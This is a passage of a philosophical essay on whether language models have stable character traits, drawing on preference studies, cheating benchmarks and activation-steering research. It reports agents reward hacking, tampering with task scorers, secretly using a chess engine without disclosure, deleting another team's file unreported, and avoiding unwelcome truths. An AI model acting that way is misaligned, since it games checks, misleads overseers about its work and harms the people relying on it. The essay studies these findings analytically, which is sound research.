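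Other changes of format have effects that follow a rule. If a model favours whichever option comes first, an experimenter can use that simple rule to predict thousands of answers. This is a stable disposition, though not a moral one, and experimenters can correct for it by presenting both orders and averaging the results. Changes of wording alone can also have large, unexplained effects. Harry and Feng simulated a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial and compared the direction of six effects with the published results. With a fixed persona, the simulation matched five. When they added one neutral sentence naming the theme of the advertisement, it matched none, while guessing would have matched three on average.

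### Stating the shifts as conditional traits

Mischel and Shoda's reply supports attributing character to models only if the changes in a model's behavior across situations follow rules that carry over to new cases. A rule as narrow as "after this exact prompt, it writes this exact answer" is true of every model at temperature zero, but it doesn't help the manager predict how the model will respond to a different prompt.

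In the moral experiment, Shaw and colleagues asked Qwen about short descriptions of 500 acts by other people. The average probability of the verdict "It's wrong" was 17 per cent after neutral texts and 33 per cent after unpleasant ones. So "in a bad mood, Qwen condemns people" looks like a reasonable first guess at a conditional trait.

It does not carry over to longer cases. The team also used 250 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Qwen blamed the writer alone with a probability of 49 per cent when no text preceded the post, 22 per cent after neutral texts and 12 per cent after unpleasant ones. The probability that it blamed both sides rose only from 4 per cent after neutral texts to 6 per cent after unpleasant ones, so unpleasant texts made Qwen more lenient towards the writer overall. A rule that fits both results has to include the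 type of case as well as the text, and a third type might require another exception.

GPT-4.1's verdicts hardly shifted. Its harshest verdicts on the short descriptions came after neutral texts, which no theory about moods would predict. A broad statement such as "it follows moral rules in clear cases" described this model's behaviour well under every condition in the experiment. That statement is weak by Doris's standard, because all four models followed the rules at least 96 per cent of the time without a text. The unpleasant texts made the clear cases harder, so responses given after them are better evidence about character than responses to the cases alone.

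Harry and colleagues report a different kind of steadiness. They gave three models the same value-laden questions from users with six different psychological profiles, and the models answered a panicking user much as they answered a confident one. They regard this as a fault, because a good teacher would reassure the panicking student first. Insensitivity to the situation is not always a virtue, since folk character theory expects a kind person to treat different people differently.

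A conditional trait should at least survive a test on cases that weren't used to find it. Suppose the office manager notices that her model deletes files without asking when she says she is in a hurry. In her records this happened in 28 of 40 rushed jobs and 8 of 40 unhurried ones. She could copy 40 new folders and run the model on each several times with the remark about hurrying and several times without it. If it deletes without asking in about two thirds of the rushed runs and a fifth of the others, she has found a disposition she can plan around, for instance by never telling it she is in a hurry. If the rates are 45 and 42 per cent, the original pattern probably came from the particular folders or from luck. The repeated runs on each folder would also show her how much of the remaining variation is noise.

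## Evidence for stable dispositions in models

The office manager's 40-folder test checks one model for one disposition. In 2026, two research teams each looked for dispositions in 20 models, one by letting the models choose their own work and the other by giving them chances to cheat. Both teams found regularities. Eliminativists have to explain these, because they argue for dropping traits on the assumption that systematic tests don't find any.

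### Choosing what to work on

*AI Revealed Preferences* required models to act on their choices, unlike most studies of professed values. Given two options, the model named one on the first line of its reply and then started work on it. The study tested models from ten developers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4.

In one experiment, models chose between two batches of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that picks the short batch may only be avoiding a long reply, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed replies of the same length. The models usually picked the short batch more often when the task was tedious. This difference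 tended to be larger in models with greater general ability. Its correlation with an index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58, which is not significant, among nine that never do.

The researchers call this tedium aversion, but the models may have been cautious, since a disposition to avoid error-prone work would produce the same choices. The prompt told them not to show any working, and a model that sorts 160 words in one pass will probably misplace a few, whereas a metaphor has no single correct answer. A task that is dull but hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help to separate the two explanations.

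In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers used 180 questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions, including one about what is so special about fungi. To make the leisure questions, they let models write essays on any topic and had a language model write a question that each essay might answer.

The results are on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If two questions have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model picks A with probability

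$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

If two categories have equal scores, a model has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. If their scores differ by 600 points, the chance that it prefers the higher-scoring one is $1/(1+10^{-1.5})$, or about 97 per cent. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points. Leisure questions came first for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations scored well below average for all 20 models.

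The models preferred leisure questions, which cover the sort of subject that models write about when nobody gives them one. This link between two kinds of behaviour is a small sign of breadth. But part of the preference may be for style, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affect its score when the other features stay the same.

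| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model picks it over a question that differs only in this |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer would help a great deal | +204 | 76 per cent |
| High risk that the answer does harm | −120 | 33 per cent |
| The asker would not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14 per cent |
| Obscene | −463 | 7 per cent |

The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. A chatbot seldom chooses its questions, so this disposition would matter most in an agent that picks its next job from a list. The labels are also a problem, because each model decided for itself which questions had unwelcome answers, and the models agreed only moderately. The aversion depended noticeably on whether the researchers used a model's own labels or the majority's. A model might call an answer unwelcome because it tends to avoid the question for some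 other reason. Mischel and Shoda would read this dependence on labels more favourably, since they expect a disposition to depend on what a situation means to the individual in it.

### Preferences that most models share

The models ranked the ten question categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. These preferences are therefore more characteristic of language models as a group than of any one model.

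A shared disposition still counts against eliminativism. Nearly everyone prefers sugar to quinine, and a cook can rely on this, though nobody would mention it when describing a friend. People use traits both to predict what someone will do and to tell one person from another, and shared preferences help only with prediction. If models generally avoid giving unwelcome answers, the office manager can plan for that whichever model she buys, but knowing this won't help her choose one.

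The models agreed less when they chose between professional jobs, such as accountant or estate agent. Their rankings of nine economic sectors had a median correlation of 0.53, and some pairs of models had unrelated preferences. Scientific and technical work came first overall and real estate last. The models had to begin the job they chose, and the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without warning.

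Lower agreement could mean more individual character or more noise. To estimate the model-specific share of behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar do, researchers would need to offer each model the same pairs again. Sessions in which models chose what to do give some hints of individuality. When the models could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative. But when they had a computer terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

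More capable models also had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, the rate of cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) correlated with ability at −0.67. Part of the trend comes from position bias. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever job came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1, so its choices are weak evidence of which jobs it prefers. The count of cycles, unlike the scores, is not corrected for position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and a non-significant −0.25 for the jobs. The researchers reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them, which is true, but a habit of picking the first option isn't a preference about work.

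### Twenty models with a chance to cheat

Models differ far more in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often 20 models cheat during ordinary agentic tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheats in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. The average was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

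According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, so chance would rarely change a model's rate by ten points or more. The figures for the three Google models also show that a reputation for cheating belongs to a particular release, not to a company or brand.

We can also infer something about how cheating was spread across the 25 scenarios from the lowest and highest averages. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates average 0.8 per cent, so they add up to 20 percentage points. Even if all its cheating happened in one scenario, it cheated in only a fifth of its runs there. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates add up to 1,570 points, and no scenario can contribute more than 100, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25. We can infer much less from an average in the middle. Gemini 4 Hydrogen might have cheated occasionally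 in every scenario, or it might have cheated every time in four scenarios, often in one more and never in the rest.

"Cheating" may also be too broad a word, because two models with the same cheating rate could have different faults. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The office manager would call that reckless. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the program that scores the task, which is closer to dishonesty.

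### The same ranking on new tasks

A model's cheating rate measures its behavior only in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. The rates become evidence of a trait if the models keep roughly the same order on other tasks. The rates can change, since some tasks offer more temptation than others, just as all students may cheat more in an unsupervised exam while the same students still cheat the most.

The closest comparison so far is inconclusive. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as going outside the scope of the task or breaking the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates for five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1 and 7.8 per cent.

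In AISI's test, all three OpenAI models cheated more than both Claude models, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model in Gray Swan's test. This difference is compatible with lasting traits, because AISI tested earlier OpenAI releases and OpenAI may have changed their successors' behaviour through training. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

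*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) gets around the detection problem by planting loopholes in existing coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. If the models that appear in both tests ranked similarly in each, it would be much more reasonable to call some of them cheats.

The comparison has to keep the social situation the same, because it can affect behaviour enormously. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that worked in teams and shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, compared with 94 per cent of those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents even copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An effect this large favours situationism. When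 nearly everyone cheats, cheating is also weak evidence about anyone's character, for the reason Doris gives about sociable behaviour at parties.

Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had earlier seen an empty record. The tendency to cheat therefore outlasted the situation that produced it. Since the two groups differed in what they had seen, this disposition seems to belong to an agent's history, not its weights.

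Small changes to the instructions can also change a model's behavior. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an OpenAI Astra model that it would play chess to test "your ability". The model was apparently an earlier release than the one Gray Swan tested. It secretly used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as relying on its own reasoning. In five more games, the model never used the program, and it lost. It may have originally counted the tools on its computer as part of its ability. Failing to disclose the chess program still looks bad, but a model that stops as soon as the rule is clear differs from one that breaks clear rules, and a single cheating rate doesn't distinguish between them.

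A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *AI Revealed Preferences* accepts that this could have affected its results, but points out that the choices it studied had no obvious right answer. Tests of cheating do have one, so a low rate of cheating in them is weaker evidence of honesty at work than a measured preference for fungi is of a real one.

### Trait directions in the activations

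Researchers have also looked in models' activations for causes of trait-like behaviour, because behaviour alone does not show whether a model's cautious acts have a common cause.

One method is to make a persona vector. The researcher writes one instruction that tells the model to display a trait and another that tells it to do the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both instructions. The researcher then averages the activations in one layer over each set of answers and takes the difference:

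$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

Because the questions are the same, their subject matter largely cancels out, and what is left should represent the trait. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger if $\alpha$ is positive and weaker if it is negative. This method, called steering, works like Lindsey's injection of the concept of bread.

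Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that Chen and colleagues (2025) used persona vectors to monitor deployed models for character drift, strengthen or weaken traits by steering, and filter out training data that would have instilled a trait.

Ma and colleagues turned the vector into a measure. They also recorded the average activations $\bar h_{\text{neutral}}$ under a neutral instruction and calculated how far these lie along the line from the "without" average to the "with" average:

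$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neutral}} - \bar h_{\text{without}})\cdot v}{v \cdot v}.$$

GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers at the two ends from 0 to 100, and the model's trait score is $s_{\text{without}} + c\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$, where $c$ is how far the neutral activations lie along the way from the end without the trait (0) to the end with it (1). For example, if the calm version's answers score 10 for neuroticism, the timid version's score 90, and the neutral activations lie three tenths of the way from calm to timid, the model scores $10 + 0.3 \times 80 = 34$.

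They compared this measure with two questionnaires and with free-text answers that GPT-4.1-mini scored directly. Each method used ten sets of prompts. The table gives some of the average scores, with standard deviations across the ten sets.

| Model and trait | 50-statement questionnaire | 120-statement questionnaire | Judged answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
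| Qwen 2.5 7B, neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, agreeableness | 77.5 ± 5.1 | 85.4 ± 2.2 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

In all three small models tested, activation scores were the least variable measure of every trait. This suggests that something inside a model can stay steady while its questionnaire answers change, as the faulty-instrument explanation predicts.

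The measure is reliable, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether it predicts behaviour in other tasks. The table gives one reason to doubt that it does, since Llama's judged free-text answers scored 12 for neuroticism and its activations scored 32. The free-text answers are closer to what a user would see. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral activations may not lie on the line between the two extremes. The trait may also show in the text only once the activations pass some threshold, in which case a model could lie a third of the way towards the timid version and still write as calmly as the calm version.

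The formula will also give a score for any pair of instructions that produce different activations. A researcher could contrast "never talk like a pirate" with "talk like a pirate" and find that the default assistant lies a twentieth of the way from the first to the second. That score might be just as steady under rewording, but nobody would conclude from it that the assistant has a slight disposition to talk like a pirate.

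### One feature and many tasks

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested whether one internal cause affects behaviour in many situations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the Big Five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and searched one 8-billion-parameter model for features active mainly for one type of reaction. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they reworded every reaction, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature did not depend only on particular words.

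They then steered each feature while the model advised users in a separate set of situations. Each situation had several possible courses of action, and the table shows how often, in per cent, the model recommended one that was high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
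| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, and at least 94 per cent of the replies remained usable. Openness barely moved, though an ordinary persona prompt raised it from 40.3 to 61.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a vector made by subtracting average activations, like a persona vector, and it did much worse. Adding the neuroticism vector raised the trait score to 92.9 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the replies still made sense and followed the instructions. For extraversion and conscientiousness, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the trait score. The comparison may be unfair to this method, because they applied the vectors at a fixed strength and in the layers that contained the chosen features. It still shows that a vector named after a trait may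 not control that trait.

Zhang and colleagues next applied the same features to a test of social abilities. Adding the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and the ability to see another person's point of view, but made the model worse at managing details. Adding the neuroticism feature weakened rule-following and the pursuit of goals but improved creative skill. They note that these patterns agree with research on people. That research is extensive enough to match many patterns, so predictions made beforehand would have been more convincing. But the features affected tasks that weren't used to choose them, and they improved some abilities while weakening others, whereas steering that simply damaged the model should have weakened them all.

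These results weaken the argument that broad trait words lump together unrelated habits, because a single feature that alters advice, expressiveness and attention to detail could be their common cause.

### Steered and unsteered models

Steering a feature can show that it causes trait-like behaviour, but the model may not have the trait when nobody steers it. Wine can make a quiet man talkative, which shows that he is capable of talking a lot, not that he does so when sober. A language model should have features that represent traits, because it needs some way to distinguish timid people from reckless ones to predict what each will say.

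To connect the feature to the unsteered model's character, a researcher has to show that the feature is normally active and that the behaviour depends on it. Subtracting the neuroticism feature halved the share of neurotic recommendations, but this does not establish either point. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount whether or not the feature was active, so they may have pushed the model below its normal state instead of removing something already there. Setting the feature to zero only where it is active would be more informative. If the neurotic recommendations then disappeared, the feature would help explain the model's ordinary behaviour.

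Naming the feature is also difficult. Some researchers look inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. They typically list what a belief should do, such as fit with other beliefs and guide behaviour, and then look for an internal state that does these things. Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that other states may pass the same test. One is acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she defends him, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an investigator has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study behaviour in many contexts and should use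 internal methods as well.

Their argument seems even stronger for traits, which are themselves dispositions to behave. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that makes a model ask before it deletes files. The direction could represent caution or sounding careful in front of a user. Both would make the model ask when a user is present. The researcher could distinguish them by leaving the model overnight with a folder it might damage and nobody to ask. A cautious model would leave in place any files it was unsure about deleting.

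The names of the directions in both activation studies also depend on judgements of behaviour. Ma and colleagues began with instructions to act out a trait and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and human experts read steered replies and pick the features that seemed to change the intended trait. If the judges mistook wordy sympathy for agreeableness, the feature called "agreeableness" would be mislabelled. Activations therefore can't yet be an independent check on what people or models conclude from behaviour.

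They could become one. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but people later used them to correct that sense. A deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. People came to trust thermometers over their skin because thermometers could predict things their skin could not, such as when water would freeze.

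An activation measure of caution could be validated in the same way. Researchers could calculate it for several dozen open models, then record how often each one deletes files without asking in tasks not used to build the measure. If the scores predicted how the models ranked on these deletions, and zeroing the measured feature removed the differences in deletion rates, caution would be a good name for something inside those models. Three small models are too few for this test. The office manager also could not use such a measure on GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI gave her access to its activations.

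## Whether the failures refute or refine the folk theory

Eliminativists have to infer from the failed predictions that folk character theory is false of language models, and then infer from its falsity that models have no traits. Either inference could be mistaken even if every experiment were sound.

### From failed predictions to a false theory

Folk character theory does not predict by itself that a model's conscientiousness score will survive a reshuffled questionnaire. That prediction also assumes that the questionnaire measures conscientiousness in a language model, that the trait belongs to whatever is answering, and that nothing in the conditions hides it. If $T$ is the theory and $I$, $B$ and $C$ are the assumptions about the instrument, the bearer and the conditions, the prediction $P$ follows only from all four:

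$$(T \land I \land B \land C) \rightarrow P.$$

When $P$ fails, at least one of the four is false, but the failure does not show which.

How much a failure should count against a trait depends on how likely it was with the trait and without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{no trait}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{trait})}{P(\text{no trait})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{trait})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{no trait})}.$$

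Suppose the office manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her model is cautious, and then its score on a caution questionnaire doesn't match its behaviour. Perhaps this mismatch would occur 90 per cent of the time with a model that lacks the trait, and 70 per cent of the time even with a cautious one, because models describe themselves badly. Her estimate should then fall only to 44 per cent. If instead the model failed a trial on copied folders, which a model without the trait would fail 90 per cent of the time and a cautious one 5 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall from 50 to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented. They illustrate how many failed questionnaires can be weaker evidence than one failed trial if the questionnaires all failed for the same reason.

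The most robust findings are those that hold when researchers change their assumptions. One is that models describe their own finer habits poorly. Contreras replaced human trait words with descriptions of chatbot behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, but the self-descriptions still revealed little about the particular model.

The evidence from instability is weaker. Single answers change when an experimenter reorders the questions, but averages over many answers can be much steadier, and people who read models' replies agreed about which models were guarded. More of the instability disappears when a trait is attributed to a persona, or to a model within one conversation, instead of to the model in general. An assigned persona accounted for nearly all the variance in self-reported ADHD, and seven models' self-reports matched their decisions much more closely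 when both tests took place in one conversation. Some instability has remained so far, as three of five models never ranked moral principles the same way after the experimenters swapped the answer options.

A defender of traits can blame some failures on conditions such as a garbled prompt or a missing tool, but she can't excuse every failure this way, because a broad trait is supposed to persist when conditions change. The evidence on this differs from model to model. Unpleasant stories made a small Qwen model follow moral rules less often but hardly affected GPT-4.1. In Vaid's experiments, nearly all the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat themselves.

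### Competence and performance

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the same inference, which they call the robustness strategy, in debates about whether models can reason or understand other minds. A pupil does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, so the tutor suspects that he memorised her questions. Sceptics similarly argue that a model with the capability would succeed at every kind of task for which that capability is enough. Since the model fails at some, they conclude that the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

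Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but think sceptics often apply it too quickly. They use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because software splits the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before the network processes it, which makes the error more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

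People also fail in similar ways. After studying a list that contains "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it, but nobody concludes from this that people have no memory. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died. This error has been compared with people's readiness to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

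These replies defend claims about abilities better than claims about traits, because a trait consists mostly of what someone does over many occasions. Someone who can do long division but never does it still has the ability, whereas someone who could be careful but rarely acts that way isn't a careful person.

A better excuse for a failed attribution is that something kept the trait from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it doesn't break when dropped. Likewise, a model might be cautious but not show it, because it has to answer with a single digit or because nothing in the file listing reveals that another team uses the folder. But a defender who says this has to identify the interference and show that the trait appears once it is removed. One such excuse was that a model's answers are steady but statements about human life hide this. It failed the test, because the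 answers were still unsteady when Tosato and colleagues rewrote the statements for models.

The comparison with human error helps only where a model's errors are predictable. A psychologist who knows the word list can predict which word people will falsely remember. A model's preference for the first option is similarly predictable, but the effects of reshuffling a questionnaire are not. Sceptics need more than one failed task to make their case, because Doris's standard for a trait allows lapses.

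It is harder to decide how much of the human pattern has to be present, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. People typically feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Models probably have no beliefs if that discomfort is part of what a belief is, but even a chess computer has many if a belief is only whatever lets a system choose between moves. Caution raises the same problem, because in people it often involves worry. If worry is essential, no record of file deletions could show that a model is cautious. If asking first is enough, an ordinary computer that always displays "Are you sure you want to delete this file?" is cautious too. The computer does lack breadth, since it won't display a warning when someone is about to email the wrong client.

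### From a false theory to no traits

Even if folk character theory is false of models, they could still have traits, just as stars existed when people believed false things about them. William Lycan points out that the arguments for eliminativism about beliefs presuppose that everyday psychology is a theory. To conclude that beliefs do not exist because that theory is false, an eliminativist also needs a theory of reference, which explains what makes a word pick out a thing. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich came to doubt that a theory of reference could settle whether beliefs exist.

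On a descriptive view, a word picks out whatever fits the description that people associate with it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) outlines a method of this kind that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1972. One collects the platitudes that people accept about a mental state, replaces the name of the state with a variable, and looks for something that makes the resulting sentence true. For caution the sentence might be "there is some state that makes its owner ask before deleting things, ask again next week, hedge about contracts and describe itself as careful". Few things fit a description perfectly, so each platitude $i$ can have a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The word then refers if something fits well enough:

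$$\exists x:\ \sum_i w_i f_i(x) \ge \theta,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is 1 if $x$ fits the platitude and 0 if it does not.

Suppose persistence and prediction each have a weight of 0.3, breadth 0.25, agreement between what the model says and does 0.1, and self-knowledge 0.05. A model that reliably asks before deleting shared files, but is careless elsewhere and describes itself badly, scores 0.6 for persistence and prediction. It counts as cautious if the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Two people could therefore agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether it has the trait. On a descriptive view, a trait word refers to nothing if the theory behind it is wrong enough, but people have to decide how much error that takes.

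On a causal view, a word names whatever caused the events that led people to introduce it, even if they described that cause badly. Early nineteenth-century chemists thought atoms were indivisible. Physicists later found that atoms have parts but kept the word, because there really were small units that combined in fixed proportions. No substance leaves iron when it rusts, so "phlogiston" named nothing. If "caution" works like "atom", people could be wrong about the trait's breadth and the model's self-knowledge and still be talking about something real, namely whatever causes the model's questions. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a candidate, the activity patterns that control character traits.

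On a purely causal view of reference, a word too easily counts as referring to something real, since something always causes the pattern the word is used to explain. Burning depends on oxygen, yet nobody says that phlogiston turned out to be oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early reading of the philosopher Richard Rorty, on which talk of sensations refers to brain states much as talk of Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly refers to electrical discharges. It calls this view of reference questionable.

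It seems reasonable to require that the cause also fit the core of the description. For caution, the same cause should produce careful behaviour in more than one setting. If asking about files and hedging about law are unrelated habits, "cautious" is like "jade", a name for two different minerals. Jade is still real, but predicting how a piece will behave requires knowing which mineral it is.

Traits are also easier to defend than phlogiston, because a trait can simply be a tendency to behave in a certain way, whereas phlogiston was a hidden substance that chemists introduced to explain what they saw. If a model asks before 95 per cent of deletions, week after week, it has that tendency whether or not any single thing inside it is responsible. An eliminativist about traits in this sense has to show that the tendencies are missing, not just that the rest of the folk theory is false.

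When a description is partly right, the choice between dropping a word and revising it may be mostly verbal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that eliminating something differs from explaining what it really is. One researcher might report that models have no caution, only a habit of checking before irreversible steps, while another might report that caution in models turned out to be that habit. Both would predict the same behavior from the model.

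Grzankowski and colleagues would favour the second report, because they think science should depart from everyday usage only for good reasons. Biologists no longer count kelp as a plant, but the everyday word still guided them to the kind they were looking for. That reasoning is weaker for chatbots. Shevlin (2026) observes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that developers deliberately design these systems to seem human, and that this drives much of the growth in talk about them in mental terms. People may therefore be quick to call a model cautious because it was designed to seem human.

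### Dropping words that don't predict

The office manager doesn't need to settle whether a trait word refers to anything real. She should keep using the word only if it helps her predict the model's behavior better than the alternatives do.

An alternative to the folk theory also has to make predictions. "It only predicts the next token" is not a serious rival, because it is equally true of a model that asks before deleting a folder and one that deletes it without asking. Grzankowski and colleagues make this objection to several arguments that models' training leaves nothing for psychology to explain. They do think that training competes with psychology as an explanation of one kind of output, models' reports of conscious experience. The same seems true of models' descriptions of their own character. But the rate at which a model deletes files is still evidence about its character, wherever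 the habit came from.

A serious rival is knowledge of what models usually do. Suppose that models in general ask before 70 per cent of deletions and 60 per cent of emails to clients, while the manager's model asks before 90 and 50 per cent. Having heard that it is cautious, she forecasts 90 per cent for both. The Brier score measures the error of a forecast $q$ as the average squared difference between $q$ and what happens, counting 1 if the model asks and 0 if it does not. If the true rate is $p$, the expected error is

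$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

| Basis of the forecast | Error for deletions | Error for emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is cautious" | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| What models usually do | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.195 |
| "It asks before deleting", and otherwise what models usually do | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.175 |

In this case she should drop "cautious" and keep "asks before deleting". If the model had asked before 85 per cent of the emails, "cautious" would have had a lower average error, 0.11, than either alternative. A trait word can therefore pass this test for one model and fail it for another.

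### Eliminating, renaming and redefining

Eliminating trait words altogether is most attractive where a word leads people to stop checking. Somebody who hears that a model is honest may trust its arithmetic, its sources and its account of its own mistakes, although it may be reliable about only one of them. An eliminativist can instead report a rate, such as how often a model cheated in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, without mentioning character. But these rates are also useful evidence about how models will behave in a new scenario, and anyone who uses them to predict that the model that cheated most will also cheat more often there is attributing a lasting disposition to it, which is a trait.

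In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) want researchers to develop new concepts. They first measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". Among abstracts that mention large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024.

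Ibrahim and Cheng worry that describing models with words for human traits leads researchers to try remedies suited to people. If they call a model "sycophantic", for example, they may try prompts about independence and self-assertion. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that the word includes a judgement, since people call an answer sycophantic when it follows the prompt too closely to serve the user's goal. In other tasks, the same mirroring can help users clarify their thinking. Similarly, calling a model "deceptive" makes people more likely to treat its reply to one prompt as a trait of the whole model.

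"Mirroring" and "sycophancy" make different predictions. If a user writes that her own essay is terrible, a sycophantic model will disagree and a mirroring model will agree. If models agree with self-criticism as readily as with boasting, "mirroring" is the better word. But it still names a disposition, and it has to pass the same tests as "sycophancy." Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to eliminate human terms entirely, so their proposal is closer to refinement than to elimination.

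Ward and colleagues keep the human words for traits and tie each one to a measure and a particular range of inputs. They treat intention the same way. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and a model tells him to call an ambulance. If the model instead advises him to take aspirin once he says an ambulance is already coming, it counts as having intended him to call one. They call a trait stationary if its scores have the same distribution in each successive stretch of a conversation, and reflective if the expected score in a new stretch equals the score in an earlier one. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary. It stayed about the same whatever mixture of harmful and harmless answers the experimenters had placed earlier in the conversation. Its truthfulness became reflective after a long series of false answers.

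Such definitions make trait claims easy to refute, but also narrow. A model's score on one set of questions does not show how it would score on another, and Ward and colleagues warn that the consistency they found may not generalise. For example, a computer that always displays a warning before deleting a file would get a perfect score for caution on a test made up only of deletions.

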